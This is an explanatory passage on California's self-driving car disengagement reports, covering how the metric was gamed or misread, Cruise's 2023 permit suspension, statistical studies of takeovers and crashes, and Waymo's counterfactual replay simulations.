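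Something close to this happened at Starsky Robotics, which developed driverless trucks. In HackerNoon's *Why miles per disengagement misses the point*, the company said a status board in its office prominently displayed miles per disengagement. Management had made it clear that investors cared about the figure, and it improved over a few weeks. Then the technology chief went out with the truck and found that it still had problems. The safety driver had been avoiding disengagements when the truck didn't threaten other traffic, believing that this helped the company. Starsky gave no figures and told the story to argue against the metric, but it probably did not invent an anecdote that embarrasses it.

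Urmson described a related pressure in an interview that Claims Journal carried. If a company measures its drivers by disengagements, they may hesitate to switch the system on at a difficult moment. That would make the rate look better without any risk on the road, because the human drives through the hard part.

Holding back from a takeover is more serious, because it can cause the crash that the driver is there to prevent. In a hypothetical fleet, drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles. Each situation has a 1 percent chance of ending in a crash if the driver doesn't take over and no chance if the driver does, so the takeovers prevent one crash on average. If the drivers let half of these situations play out instead, the published rate improves from 1,000 to 2,000 miles per disengagement, but the fleet can expect an extra half a crash over the same distance.

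Drivers would presumably let the mildest cases go, which makes the added risk smaller than in this example. But they have to judge which cases are mild while the car is moving. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels about 16 metres per second and needs roughly another 17 metres to stop under hard braking, so waiting one second to see whether the system reacts nearly doubles the stopping distance. Starsky's driver relied on seeing all the traffic the truck might threaten, but in the Mountain View crash the safety driver did not see the motorcycle.

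A company can relieve the pressure on drivers by letting them take over freely and deciding afterwards which takeovers to report. Waymo used simulations to decide, and Templeton thought this was probably the right approach, since drivers should not hesitate because of a government report. Koopman worried that if a company reports only the cases in which the simulated car hits something, it leaves out a car that would have missed a pedestrian by an inch. In *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, Templeton (2022) proposed grading simulated contacts by severity, with separate categories for traffic violations without contact and for concerns that proved misplaced. He doubted that companies would all measure these the same way without audits.

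### Why consumer advocates defended the reports

While the companies were trying to attract investors and win permits, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog wanted the reports as evidence that the cars still needed a human. When Google's first figures came out, Consumer Watchdog's privacy director, John Simpson, argued that they showed why the law should require a licensed driver in such vehicles, according to an article on the group's site. Two years later he told Bigelow that "it's only because of California's rules" that the public could learn what happened when companies used public roads as private laboratories.

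Consumer Watchdog was justified in using the reports to show what kinds of things went wrong. Its *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* cited Waymo's trouble with construction zones, with other road users and with perceiving its surroundings. A single honest entry is enough to establish that a failure occurred, and nobody outside the company would have known about it without the filing.

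Its use of the totals was weaker, because most of the disengagements came from two small research programmes. For 2017, twelve companies reported 2,304 disengagements in 507,126 miles, or one every 220 miles, and Simpson said this was not nearly safe enough for deployment. But Bosch and Mercedes-Benz accounted for 1,440 of those disengagements in only 2,542 miles, and Bosch said its cars were testing unusual situations for systems it had no near-term plans to sell. The other ten companies averaged one disengagement every 584 miles. Simpson may still have been right about deployment.

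The companies could also have answered some of their own objections by adding speeds, distances or simulation results to their reports. Jim McPherson, a lawyer specialising in autonomous vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's criticisms were valid but others "come across as disingenuous", because companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. Smith suggested detailed testing summaries as a better way to earn trust, but Hawkins wrote in 2020 that no company had published one.

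### Nuro's fall in 2025

A large change in the disengagement rate can reveal little. For example, Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, according to Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. At the time, the group was campaigning against a ballot measure by Uber that would limit liability for its driverless cars.

Chance can't explain the fall. Nuro had 244 disengagements in 2025, but would have had about 77 at its 2024 rate. Something must have changed, but Nuro does not appear to have publicly explained what.

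Waymo's distance per disengagement dropped sharply in 2021 from about 30,000 miles the year before. Waymo attributed the drop to a new vehicle, the electric Jaguar, and Templeton thought the company's move from Silicon Valley to San Francisco might have contributed. Nuro was preparing a robotaxi based on a Lucid car in 2025, so a change of vehicle may have had the same effect, but that is a guess.

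Over a longer period, the rate looks even less like a measure of progress. Nuro reported one disengagement every 2,022 miles in 2019, almost the same as in 2024, though its cars surely changed during five years of development. Waymo's test cars averaged 19,234 miles per disengagement in 2025, fewer than in 2020, even though Waymo had driven tens of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel by 2025. Zoox reported 60,682 miles per disengagement, about three times Waymo's figure, based on only 20 disengagements.

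### Cruise before it lost its driverless permits

Cruise is a test case for whether a low disengagement rate predicts safe driving without a human. It reported one disengagement every 1,254 miles in 2017 and about one every 40,000 in 2021. For 2022 it reported nine in about 863,000 miles, or one every 96,000. The true rate is uncertain with so few events, but it was probably lower than one every 50,000 miles. By Templeton's rough estimate, human drivers have a minor scrape every 100,000 miles. He had argued from the previous year's figures that several companies were close enough to human performance to deploy.

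In August 2023, days after Cruise won approval for 24-hour commercial service, its driverless cars stopped at intersections and blocked emergency responders, according to the California State Assembly. TTD's *Sample of Incidents Involving Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2023), a list by a federation of transport unions, includes a collision with a fire engine, a car stuck in wet cement, and at least six cars that stopped near a music festival and caused a traffic jam. Cruise blamed the jam on wireless connectivity.

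On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It judged the cars unsafe for the public and found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

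A company could therefore report a very low rate and still have serious problems once it removed the safety driver. One reason may be that companies did not have to report every kind of takeover. If a test car stalls in traffic, the safety driver drives it out of the way. In Templeton's terms that is a traffic intervention, so Cruise's cars could have stalled often in 2022 without adding to the nine takeovers the company reported, though the filing doesn't show whether they did.

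Cruise had earlier reported few disengagements but relatively frequent crashes. In the last three months of the 2017 reporting year, it drove 5,224 miles per disengagement, close to Waymo's 5,596 for the whole year. Yet in two of those months it reported more crashes than disengagements, according to Bigelow. Over the full year, Cruise had one crash every 6,270 miles, compared with one every 88,136 for Waymo. Cruise pointed to San Francisco's difficult traffic. Other drivers may also have caused many of the crashes, and a takeover might not have prevented those.

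The case doesn't prove that the rate has no predictive value. It involves only one company, and the DMV acted partly because of what Cruise had told it. The suspended permits covered only cars without safety drivers, and Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers. A safety driver who felt the October impact would probably have kept the car still, and the pedestrian would not have been dragged. But the situation was so unusual that Cruise's 863,000 test miles are unlikely to have included anything like it, and a rate calculated from those miles could not have been used to predict it.

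## What statistical studies of the reports found

Most academic studies of California's disengagement reports describe how fast drivers reacted, who or what started the disengagement and what cause the company gave. Fewer treat the disengagement rate as a measure of reliability or try to connect disengagements to crashes. The descriptive findings are more certain because they don't depend on guessing what would have happened without the driver.

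### How fast drivers respond to an alarm

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first filings, which covered 460,097 autonomous miles from September 2014 to November 2015. Google drove 92 percent of them. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times, while other companies wrote entries such as "< 1 sec". Google's drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to assume control across 165 system failures, and Mercedes-Benz's drivers averaged 0.84 seconds across 487. An older study had measured a reaction time of 0.82 seconds for drivers braking in test cars.

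The average reaction time was almost the same at two companies with very different cars, so it is probably a fair figure for trained drivers who are watching the road. But the Mercedes-Benz times had a standard deviation of 0.90 seconds, which is larger than their mean. Since reaction times can't be negative, some drivers must have taken much longer than average. A driver one standard deviation slower than the mean would take 1.74 seconds to react, during which a car at 35 miles per hour travels 27 metres.

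The study found no significant differences in reaction time between causes or types of road, but some of the categories had very few cases. System failures accounted for 652 of the reaction times, other road users for 11, bad weather for 10 and construction zones for 5. Of the system failures, 639 happened on streets and 13 on highways.

Reaction times also rose as each company accumulated miles, which Dixit and colleagues attributed to growing trust in the car. The correlations were statistically significant but very weak (0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google). Accumulated mileage therefore explains less than 3 percent of the variation in reaction times, and a change of drivers or alarms could easily have had an effect that small.

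Their other evidence about trust is a correlation of 0.73 between the monthly rates of automatic and manual disengagements per mile. They argued that drivers who had seen the system fail were more inclined to take over. That is plausible, but bad software or a difficult route would also raise both rates. The data came from Google and Mercedes-Benz, whose overall rates differed by a factor of several hundred. If one company is high on both measures and the other low on both, pooling their months produces a strong correlation whether or not trust has any effect.

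### Who took over, and for what stated reason

Boggs and colleagues examined 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes, according to the literature review in Grandhi, Gore and Pulugurtha (2025), *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* reports that Boggs and colleagues attributed 89 percent of the disengagements they sampled to the automated system: 35 percent to planning, 26 percent to hardware and software, 21 percent to perception and 7 percent to vehicle control. Test drivers were more likely to start a disengagement on streets than on freeways, but without the mileage for each type of road, this doesn't show that streets had a higher disengagement rate.

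Reading so many entries by hand is slow, and some companies sent in scanned or handwritten pages. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021) automated the work in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*. Three student workers marked the words that described a cause in a sample of entries, and the researchers trained a language model to do the same for the rest. The model scored 0.90 out of 1 for agreement with the students' labels. This is a good score, but it doesn't show whether the companies gave the true causes.

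In the 9,511 cases that the researchers sorted by both cause and initiator, test drivers had started 82 percent of the disengagements:

| Stated cause | Started by the system | Started by the test driver |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 322 | 998 |
| Localisation and mapping | 106 | 221 |
| Planning | 775 | 1,423 |
| Control | 71 | 2,291 |
| The test driver, e.g. discomfort | 0 | 1,534 |
| Other drivers and vehicles | 1 | 337 |
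| Environment, general faults and other | 475 | 957 |

A fifth of the drivers' takeovers are categorized as due to the test driver's discomfort or distrust. Many of these were probably precautionary, though a driver's unease can be justified. The 337 takeovers because of other drivers and vehicles seem more likely to have prevented crashes.

The finding that humans start most disengagements depends heavily on which entries the researchers keep. Khan and colleagues found a similar share, 86 percent, for 2022 and 2023, but Boggs and colleagues found only a quarter in their sample. Zhang and colleagues left out Apple and Uber, whose entries repeated the same wording, and dropped descriptions of fewer than five words. That left 14,282 reports from seven years, less than a tenth of the number Boggs and colleagues examined for a shorter period. So no single share describes the whole series, and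 an average over all companies mostly reflects the companies that filed the most entries.

Repeated descriptions cause a similar problem in Ward (2024), *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, which found only 312 different descriptions among the 6,584 disengagements reported for 2023. Ward used software to sort the descriptions into eight groups by topic, then counted the disengagements in each. One group, for behaviour that a safe driver would not expect, contained 54 percent of all the disengagements. Of these, 1,926 involved a wrong prediction that led to an unsatisfactory plan for the car's movement.

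Ward concluded that self-driving cars still had a long way to go before they could share the road with human drivers. The counts depend too much on stock phrases to support that conclusion, since a single sentence can group together a thousand different takeovers, harmless or not. Anderberg and Olsson, whose work Ward reviews, tried to turn the reports into virtual test scenarios but found that many entries lacked the information needed to reconstruct the situation.

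### Disengagements as repeated failures

Engineers have long used statistical models to track how often a product fails while its makers are still improving it. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, applied such a model to four companies' disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. They chose this period because companies had begun to give the exact date of each disengagement. In simplified form, the model is:

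expected disengagements of a car on day t = λ(t) × thousands of miles the car drives that day

λ(t) is the fleet's disengagement rate per thousand miles on day t. If λ is 0.1 and a car drives 100 miles in a day, the expected number of disengagements is 0.01, or one per hundred such days. The researchers used the mileage and dates to estimate λ(t), fitting three standard formulas from software engineering and a more flexible curve that could bend several times.

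| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Fitted rate per 1,000 miles, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,136 | 224 | about 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony.ai | 23 | 190,871 | 43 | 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 97,780 | 58 | constant at 0.6 |

Hong and colleagues took the falling rates as evidence of more reliable technology. Pony.ai's hundredfold improvement is the least convincing of these results, because all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. The declines at Waymo and Cruise are based on much more driving. After adjusting for mileage, the researchers found almost no sign that some cars in a fleet disengaged more often than others, so a few faulty cars can't explain the rates. The researchers couldn't run the same check on safety drivers because the files don't identify them.

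A related type of model can forecast the number of miles to the next disengagement. It assumes that software faults cause failures at random and that engineers try to fix each fault once it appears, so the gaps between failures tend to grow. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted several such models to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, so the researchers compared each model's past forecasts with what had happened and corrected for the bias. The corrected forecasts had a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

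That estimate agrees well with Waymo's own 2018 average of one disengagement every 11,017 miles. The median gap between disengagements is shorter than the average because a few very long gaps raise the average. If disengagements happen at random at a constant rate, a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles corresponds to an average of about 10,000 to 11,500 miles.

These models can forecast disengagements reasonably well, which is useful for planning tests. Zhao and colleagues warned against using them to judge safety, because a software update could make the car much worse and the forecast would not change until the next failure. They also considered it wrong, and potentially dangerous, to treat the disengagement rate as an indicator of safety. They developed a Bayesian method that combines road-test results with earlier evidence about a car's safety, but applied it to fatalities and crashes, not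 disengagements.

### What a falling rate can mean

Bloomfield and colleagues listed several things besides better technology that can change the rate: the roads, the drivers' trust, the threshold at which the system raises an alarm, and the company's reporting practice. Suppose a fleet goes from 20 disengagements per 100,000 miles to 10. The effect on crashes depends on the reason:

| Reason for the fall | Crash risk with nobody to take over | Crash risk with a safety driver |
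|---|---|---|
| Better software | Lower | Probably lower |
| Drivers trust the car more | Same | Same or higher |
| Easier routes | Lower on those routes only | Lower on those routes only |
| Less sensitive alarm | Depends on whether the lost alarms were needed | Depends on whether the lost alarms were needed |
| Company reports fewer takeovers | Same | Same |

Better software probably lowers the risk when a safety driver is present, but this is uncertain because, as Zhao and colleagues warned, it most likely makes drivers less able to step in when needed. The remaining failures, though fewer, could then be more dangerous.

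Separating manual from automatic disengagements could help distinguish these reasons, since trust mainly affects manual takeovers and the alarm threshold affects automatic ones. However, the studies that did this found conflicting results. *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* (Sinha, Chand and colleagues, 2021) reports a model in which each additional month of testing raised the probability that a disengagement was automatic by 0.014, or about 17 percentage points in a year. But Ward cites a different study of data up to 2019, in which automatic disengagements became rarer with experience while the rate of manual ones stayed high. If that study is right, growing trust can't be the main reason for falling rates, because it should have reduced manual takeovers first.

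Sinha and colleagues spent more than three months converting the reports into a usable dataset, and two of them extracted the data independently to catch errors. The team pointed out that the reports contain no information about the safety drivers, such as their attitude to risk, so researchers can't adjust for the differences in caution that Koopman described.

Other apparent causes of disengagements may reflect differences between companies. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* reports Wang and Li's finding that cars with more than five radar sensors had fewer disengagements. A company usually fits the same sensors to its whole fleet, so the cars with more radar may also have had better software or easier routes, or their companies may have counted fewer kinds of events as disengagements. Adding radar to another company's cars might therefore not reduce disengagements.

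Some recent work still takes the rate at face value. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the DMV's data as one of the most reliable public sources for long-term reliability. Its table of rates includes a column for yearly improvement and starts with Waymo's 21 disengagements in 628,839 miles in 2020. A count of 21 is compatible with a true average of about 13 to 32 over that distance, or one disengagement every 20,000 to 48,000 miles. A year-to-year change within that range may be due to chance, even if nothing about the cars, roads or drivers changed.

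*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) repeats the earlier critics' point that the disengagement rate depends on the test conditions as well as the system. However, a large and lasting fall in one company's rate is at least some evidence of better software, particularly if the company tested on the same streets and gave its drivers the same instructions.

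The mileage figures have fewer problems than the disengagement counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) does not use the disengagements and calculates incidents per mile from the 23.4 million autonomous miles driven from 2020 to 2024. Its weakness is that the incidents come from several places, while the miles come only from California.

### The missing step from disengagements to crashes

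Even a perfectly measured disengagement rate would have to go through one more calculation:

prevented crashes per mile = disengagements per mile × share of disengagements that prevented a crash

The share is the average of the probabilities p_i introduced at the beginning, less any crashes that takeovers caused. The files do not contain it, and it matters enormously. At one disengagement every 10,000 miles:

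| Share that prevented a crash | Miles per prevented crash |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000,000 |

Bloomfield and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.7 crashes per million miles for cars in the United States in 2018, or one every 213,000 miles. Without their safety drivers, the test cars would have had 10 additional crashes per million miles if the share were 10 percent, about twice the national rate, and 0.1 if it were 0.1 percent, about a fiftieth of the national rate. The comparison is rough because national figures leave out many minor scrapes and the test cars drove on different roads.

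The best company in 2019 reported 76 disengagements per million miles. If more than about 6 percent of them prevented a crash, removing the safety drivers would have added more than 4.7 crashes per million miles, the rate for ordinary cars. The filings don't show whether the share was higher or lower than that.

The share of takeovers that prevent crashes can also change, so researchers cannot estimate it once and apply it to every year. If drivers learned to skip nine out of ten takeovers, none of which would have prevented a crash, the rate of takeovers would fall from one every 10,000 miles to one every 100,000. The share would rise tenfold, and the number of prevented crashes per mile would stay the same. A researcher who kept using the old share would wrongly conclude that the car had become ten times safer.

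Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a similar loss of detail. They imagined a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions about whether to intervene. It intervenes twice without need and misses two real dangers. If the log records only "four failures", a reader can't tell whether the monitor missed four dangers, raised four false alarms, or did some of each. They proved that conclusions drawn from such coarse data can be dangerously optimistic even when the analyst tries to be cautious.

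Their example concerns software, but a count of takeovers hides the same kind of detail, because it lumps necessary interventions together with unnecessary ones.

### Attempts to link disengagements to crashes

Several researchers looked for a connection in the crash reports, which companies also had to file. Dixit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between a company's autonomous miles and its crashes in a month. For Google alone, which had nine of the ten crashes, the correlation was 0.49 and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The correlation between cumulative miles and cumulative crashes was 0.98, but a high figure was almost inevitable because both totals can only rise. These correlations show that cars that drive more crash more, but they don't involve disengagements.

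Other studies calculated how often disengagements end in a crash. Favarò and colleagues, who studied trends and causes in the reports up to January 2017, found one crash for every 178 disengagements, according to Ward. Banerjee and colleagues reported that 0.8 percent of disengagements, or one in 125, led to a crash. That figure matches all 42 crashes in their data divided by the 5,328 disengagements, but only 23 percent of the crashes, about ten, involved a disengagement. Counting only those ten gives 0.2 percent, or about one in 530.

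Neither figure measures the share of takeovers that prevented a crash, because a crash after a disengagement is one that the takeover failed to prevent, or perhaps caused. The proportion of disengagements followed by a crash would be zero if drivers had prevented a crash in half of all takeovers and never failed, but also if every takeover had been unnecessary.

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* covers 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself until the crash or shortly before. Disengagements occurred in 41 of them. Of these, 19 were precautionary takeovers by the driver, 16 were due to a reckless road user, 3 were due to an unwanted movement by the car, 2 were planned, and 1 was a driver's error. None followed a fault in the car's perception, hardware or software.

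Nineteen precautionary takeovers came before a collision, which is evidence against dismissing such takeovers as harmless. Another road user hit the test car in 32 of the 41 cases, so most of the collisions were probably not the safety driver's fault. The study also reports that a collision immediately followed 68 percent of the disengagements in these crashes, with no other manoeuvre in between. The sample does not include the many takeovers that ended safely, so this percentage does not apply to disengagements in general.

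The same study compares Cruise and Waymo over five years, a longer period than the 2017 figures cover. Waymo had 15 crashes per million test miles and Cruise had 67, about 4.5 times as many. In the last two of those years, Cruise's disengagement rate was only about 1.4 times Waymo's, according to Hong and colleagues. The periods don't match exactly, and San Francisco's traffic may again account for some of Cruise's crashes. Still, anyone who had used disengagements to predict crashes would have greatly underestimated the difference between the two companies.

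Khattak and colleagues built a model with three possible outcomes: no disengagement, a disengagement without a crash, and a disengagement with a crash. According to Sinha and colleagues, problems with the automated system and the actions of other road users both made a disengagement without a crash more likely. But this outcome includes both a driver who saved a cyclist's life and a driver who took over for no good reason. Grandhi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wu and colleagues that found an association between disengagements and crash risk. Difficult traffic could cause both, so the association doesn't show how often a takeover prevented a crash.

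Comparing places could remove some of the differences between companies and routes. Sinha and colleagues worked out the coordinates of crashes from the street names in the crash reports, but the disengagement reports gave only the type of road. In a shuttle trial at a university in North Carolina, operators recorded the coordinates and speed at every disengagement. The data, published by Grandhi and colleagues, show that two of the route's seven segments accounted for 160 of the 244 disengagements. On the segment with the most disengagements, 63 of 82 had technical or signal-related causes, so a cluster of disengagements does not necessarily mark a place where crashes are likely.

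## How developers simulate what would have happened without the takeover

Companies that test self-driving cars have the speeds, positions and sensor recordings around each takeover, which their filings left out. With this data, a company can rebuild the scene on a computer, remove the human's action and let the automated system drive on. Developers call this a counterfactual or "what if" simulation. It gives an answer about what would have happened without a particular takeover, which a statistical study of the filings could not do.

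### The procedure

Schwall and colleagues described how Waymo replayed the takeovers from a year of testing around Phoenix, Arizona:

1. Waymo gives a simulator the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the sensor recordings. The self-driving software then drives the simulated car onward for a few seconds.
2. Waymo compares the simulated car's positions with the recorded positions of everyone else on the road. If they never overlap, the result is "no contact" and the procedure ends.
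3. Where they do overlap, Waymo discards the other road user's recorded path after the takeover and substitutes a model of how that person would have reacted.
4. Waymo checks for contact again, using the new path.
5. If the simulated car still touches something, Waymo grades the severity from what it hit, how fast and at what angle.

For its published results, Waymo simulated each disengagement with the software version that had been driving the car that day, because the human prevented a crash only if that version would have crashed. A newer version would have made the results look better than they should, since Waymo's engineers add each disengagement to a library of test scenes and use those scenes to improve the software.

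The reaction models simulate how a driver responds to surprise. The simulated driver expects the car ahead to continue as before, and when it does something else, the driver brakes or swerves after a delay, within the limits of human ability. Waymo calibrated the models on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions. It has separate models for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and for different triggers, such as a car braking ahead or someone emerging from behind an obstruction.

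The severity grades come from an industry standard, ISO 26262, and run from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (possibly critical injuries). S1 means at least a 10 percent chance of a minor injury or worse. Waymo splits S1 into two groups, based on whether any vehicle's airbags would deploy. In simulated crashes, it assumes frontal airbags would deploy if the vehicle's forward speed changed by 10 miles per hour or more.

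The procedure estimates the three probabilities that determine p, the probability that a crash would have followed. The software's simulated driving shows whether the system would have corrected itself, the reaction model shows whether the other person would have avoided the conflict, and the contact check shows whether the paths would still have met. In Waymo's published replays, each result is either yes or no, so p is always 0 or 1.

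### The crosswalk example

The result depends on the reaction model in the hypothetical case of the safety driver who overrides a car slowing for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the test car and the car behind it are both travelling at 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour), 15 metres apart. Without the takeover, the software would have braked to a stop at 4 metres per second squared. If the following car keeps to its recorded path, it continues at a steady speed and hits the simulated car after 2.7 seconds. This collision is false because the recorded driver kept a steady speed only because there was nothing to brake for.

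If the driver behind reacts after 1.2 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the following car stops with about 6 metres to spare, and the result changes to "no contact".

### From a verdict to a probability

A typical reaction time may be 1.2 seconds, but drivers looking at their phones take longer. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that differences in reaction time can decide whether a collision happens, but they report results from models that give a single response to each situation, for "transparency and simplicity". Waymo also had probabilistic models of human behaviour at the time, which *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes alongside single-response models.

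In the crosswalk scene, it is easy to work out how slow the driver behind can afford to be. The test car needs 28.1 metres to stop. The following car needs 18.75 metres once its driver brakes, plus 15 metres for every second before that. With r for the reaction time in seconds, the driver avoids a collision if

15 × r + 18.75 ≤ 15 + 28.1

which means reacting within about 1.6 seconds. The probability of a crash is therefore the share of drivers who take longer than that. With an invented spread of reaction times:

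| Reaction time | Share of drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 seconds | 30% | No contact, 10 metres to spare |
| 1.2 seconds | 40% | No contact, 6 metres to spare |
| 1.5 seconds | 20% | No contact, 2 metres to spare |
| 2 seconds | 8% | Contact at 13 miles per hour |
| 3 seconds | 2% | Contact at 25 miles per hour |

The single-response model gives a probability of a crash without the takeover (p) of 0, while the spread of responses gives 0.1. In a hundred takeovers like this one, about ten would have prevented a crash, but the single-response model would count none of them. The spread also gives a probability for each level of severity. If the two cars weigh the same, each car's speed changes by about half the speed at which they collide, so only the slowest 2 percent of drivers to respond would cause a crash above Waymo's airbag threshold.

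Assuming a fixed response can also overstate the number of crashes prevented. If the gap between the cars is 8 metres, a driver who reacts after 1.2 seconds hits the test car at just under 4 miles per hour, and the takeover counts as one prevented crash. But the quickest 30 percent of drivers would have stopped in time, so the takeover should count as 0.7 of a prevented crash.

These errors are unlikely to cancel out. Because nearly all of Waymo's replays find no contact, the method rounds p down to 0 far more often than it rounds up to 1. Many of those takeovers, such as the ones at the end of a shift, do have a p of 0. But if 10,000 of the others had a p of just 0.001, the replays would miss ten prevented crashes.

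### Which way the other assumptions err

Developers sometimes have to judge how attentive the other driver was. In one of Waymo's replays, a car came toward the test car at night in the wrong lane. The simulated test car braked to a complete stop, and the oncoming car hit it at 29 miles per hour. Waymo assumed that the other driver would not have reacted at all, because the driving suggested severe impairment or fatigue. That assumption is reasonable, but the result depends on it. It overstates p if the driver might have swerved in time, while assuming that an inattentive driver is alert understates p.

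A more serious weakness is that Waymo applies the reaction models only where the initial check finds an overlap. Suppose a car starts to merge into the test car's lane, the safety driver brakes and sounds the horn, and the merging driver steers back. In the replay, the simulated test car doesn't brake or honk, but the other car still follows its recorded path and steers back. The two never overlap, so the procedure ends with "no contact" and gives the takeover a p of 0. Without the horn, however, the merging driver might have kept coming, so the takeover may have prevented a crash.

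The procedure therefore re-examines false collisions, like the one in the crosswalk example, but never false misses, where the simulation wrongly shows no contact. Schwall and colleagues accept that some events without simulated contact might have ended in a collision if, for example, the other person had been distracted. Waymo could have caught some of these by running the reaction models wherever the simulated car passed close to someone, or wherever another road user changed course just after the takeover.

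The sensor recordings cause a different problem. They come from where the human drove the car, not where the software would have taken it, so the error grows over time as the two positions separate. If the safety driver brakes hard from 34 miles per hour and the simulated car doesn't, the two are 3 metres apart after one second and 12 metres after two. The simulated car then receives images from a place it has already left. A parked van might have hidden a child from the real car but not from the simulated one, or the other way round, so the error can go in either direction.

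There are reasons to keep replays short, but a short replay leaves out whatever happens later. If the software would have stopped the car in a fast lane, another vehicle might have hit it half a minute afterwards. A replay of a few seconds would record a safe stop, so the method tends to undercount crashes in such cases.

Waymo also simulates only the first impact, although a car may hit something else after a collision. This doesn't change the number of prevented crashes, but it can understate their severity. Schwall and colleagues estimated how often this would happen from police-reported crashes on similar roads. In 99 percent of collisions between vehicles, there was only one impact or the later impacts were no more severe than the first. The figure was 95 percent for fatal collisions, so simulating one impact would understate the severity of about one in twenty of them.

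Finally, the same software may behave differently from one run to the next. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, notes that some simulators give different results when researchers repeat an identical test. Running a replay many times would also let developers estimate the probability of each response by the system, but it would not correct a mistake in the model, which every run would repeat.

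### Replay as a filter for the official reports

Companies can also use replays after a drive to decide which takeovers to report, since California's rule covered those that safety "required". Google said in its filing for 2015 that simulation helped it decide which takeovers were significant for safety. The most serious were "simulated contacts", in which the car would have hit something without the intervention. A couple of these were contacts with traffic cones, according to Robohub's *Google's detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016).

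A published count can then depend on the settings of the company's simulator. In the crosswalk scene with the 8-metre gap, the driver behind has to react within about 1.15 seconds to avoid contact. The simulation therefore produces a contact if the driver's reaction time is set to 1.2 seconds, but not if it is set to 1.1 seconds. If a company reports only simulated contacts, it would report this takeover to the DMV only with the slower setting.

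The choice of software version could matter even more. Suppose a company fixes a fault in June and uses the new software to replay the takeovers from March. The simulated car handles those situations, so the company might conclude that the takeovers weren't needed for safety, although the car on the road in March did need its driver. There is no sign that Google did this, and Waymo avoided it in its 2020 results. But companies did not have to state in their filings which version they had used, so a reader could not have ruled it out.

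The filter is useful because without it, the count would be mostly routine switch-offs. Drivers can also take over freely if the company sorts the takeovers afterwards, and sorting them by simulation is probably more consistent than having a manager judge them from drivers' notes.

Readers saw only the takeovers that remained after this filtering. Suppose a company had 5,000 takeovers unrelated to breaks or shift changes in each of two years, and reported 20 of them the first year and 10 the second. From the reported counts alone, the car would appear to have become twice as good. A reader who also had the totals could see that drivers were taking over as often as before, and could ask whether the car or the simulator had changed.

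### How developers use replays now

Replays matter most before a company removes the safety driver. Favaro, Victor and colleagues (2023) explain in *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* that Waymo expects to rely on simulation and on tests with safety drivers before it deploys a service. As driverless miles accumulate, it can rely more on what happens on the road. Waymo's report on its first million driverless miles, for instance, included only real contacts.

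The method is still in use. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo uses when it decides whether to approve a new version of its system. One is a predicted collision rate per million miles, broken down by severity, which Waymo compares with a benchmark for human drivers and with its own earlier releases. Waymo calculates this rate from real collisions, simulated collisions and near-collisions. Including near-collisions could make up for some of the crashes that a yes-or-no verdict misses, depending on how much weight Waymo gives them. Waymo has not published that weight or the rate a new version must achieve.

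Simulators have changed a great deal since 2020. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Waymo's model produces artificial camera images and matching data for lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users. They can also use a recorded drive to check, for example, whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it yielded.

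A generative model could solve much of the problem with sensor recordings. Older methods rebuild a scene from the recorded images, and according to Waymo, the rebuilt images break down when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one, because the car never filmed the missing parts. A generative model fills them in. But if a parked van hid the pavement from every camera, the model has to generate what was behind it, and a pedestrian added there may change whether the replay ends in a crash. Waymo has shown that the results look realistic, but it has published no figures on their accuracy.

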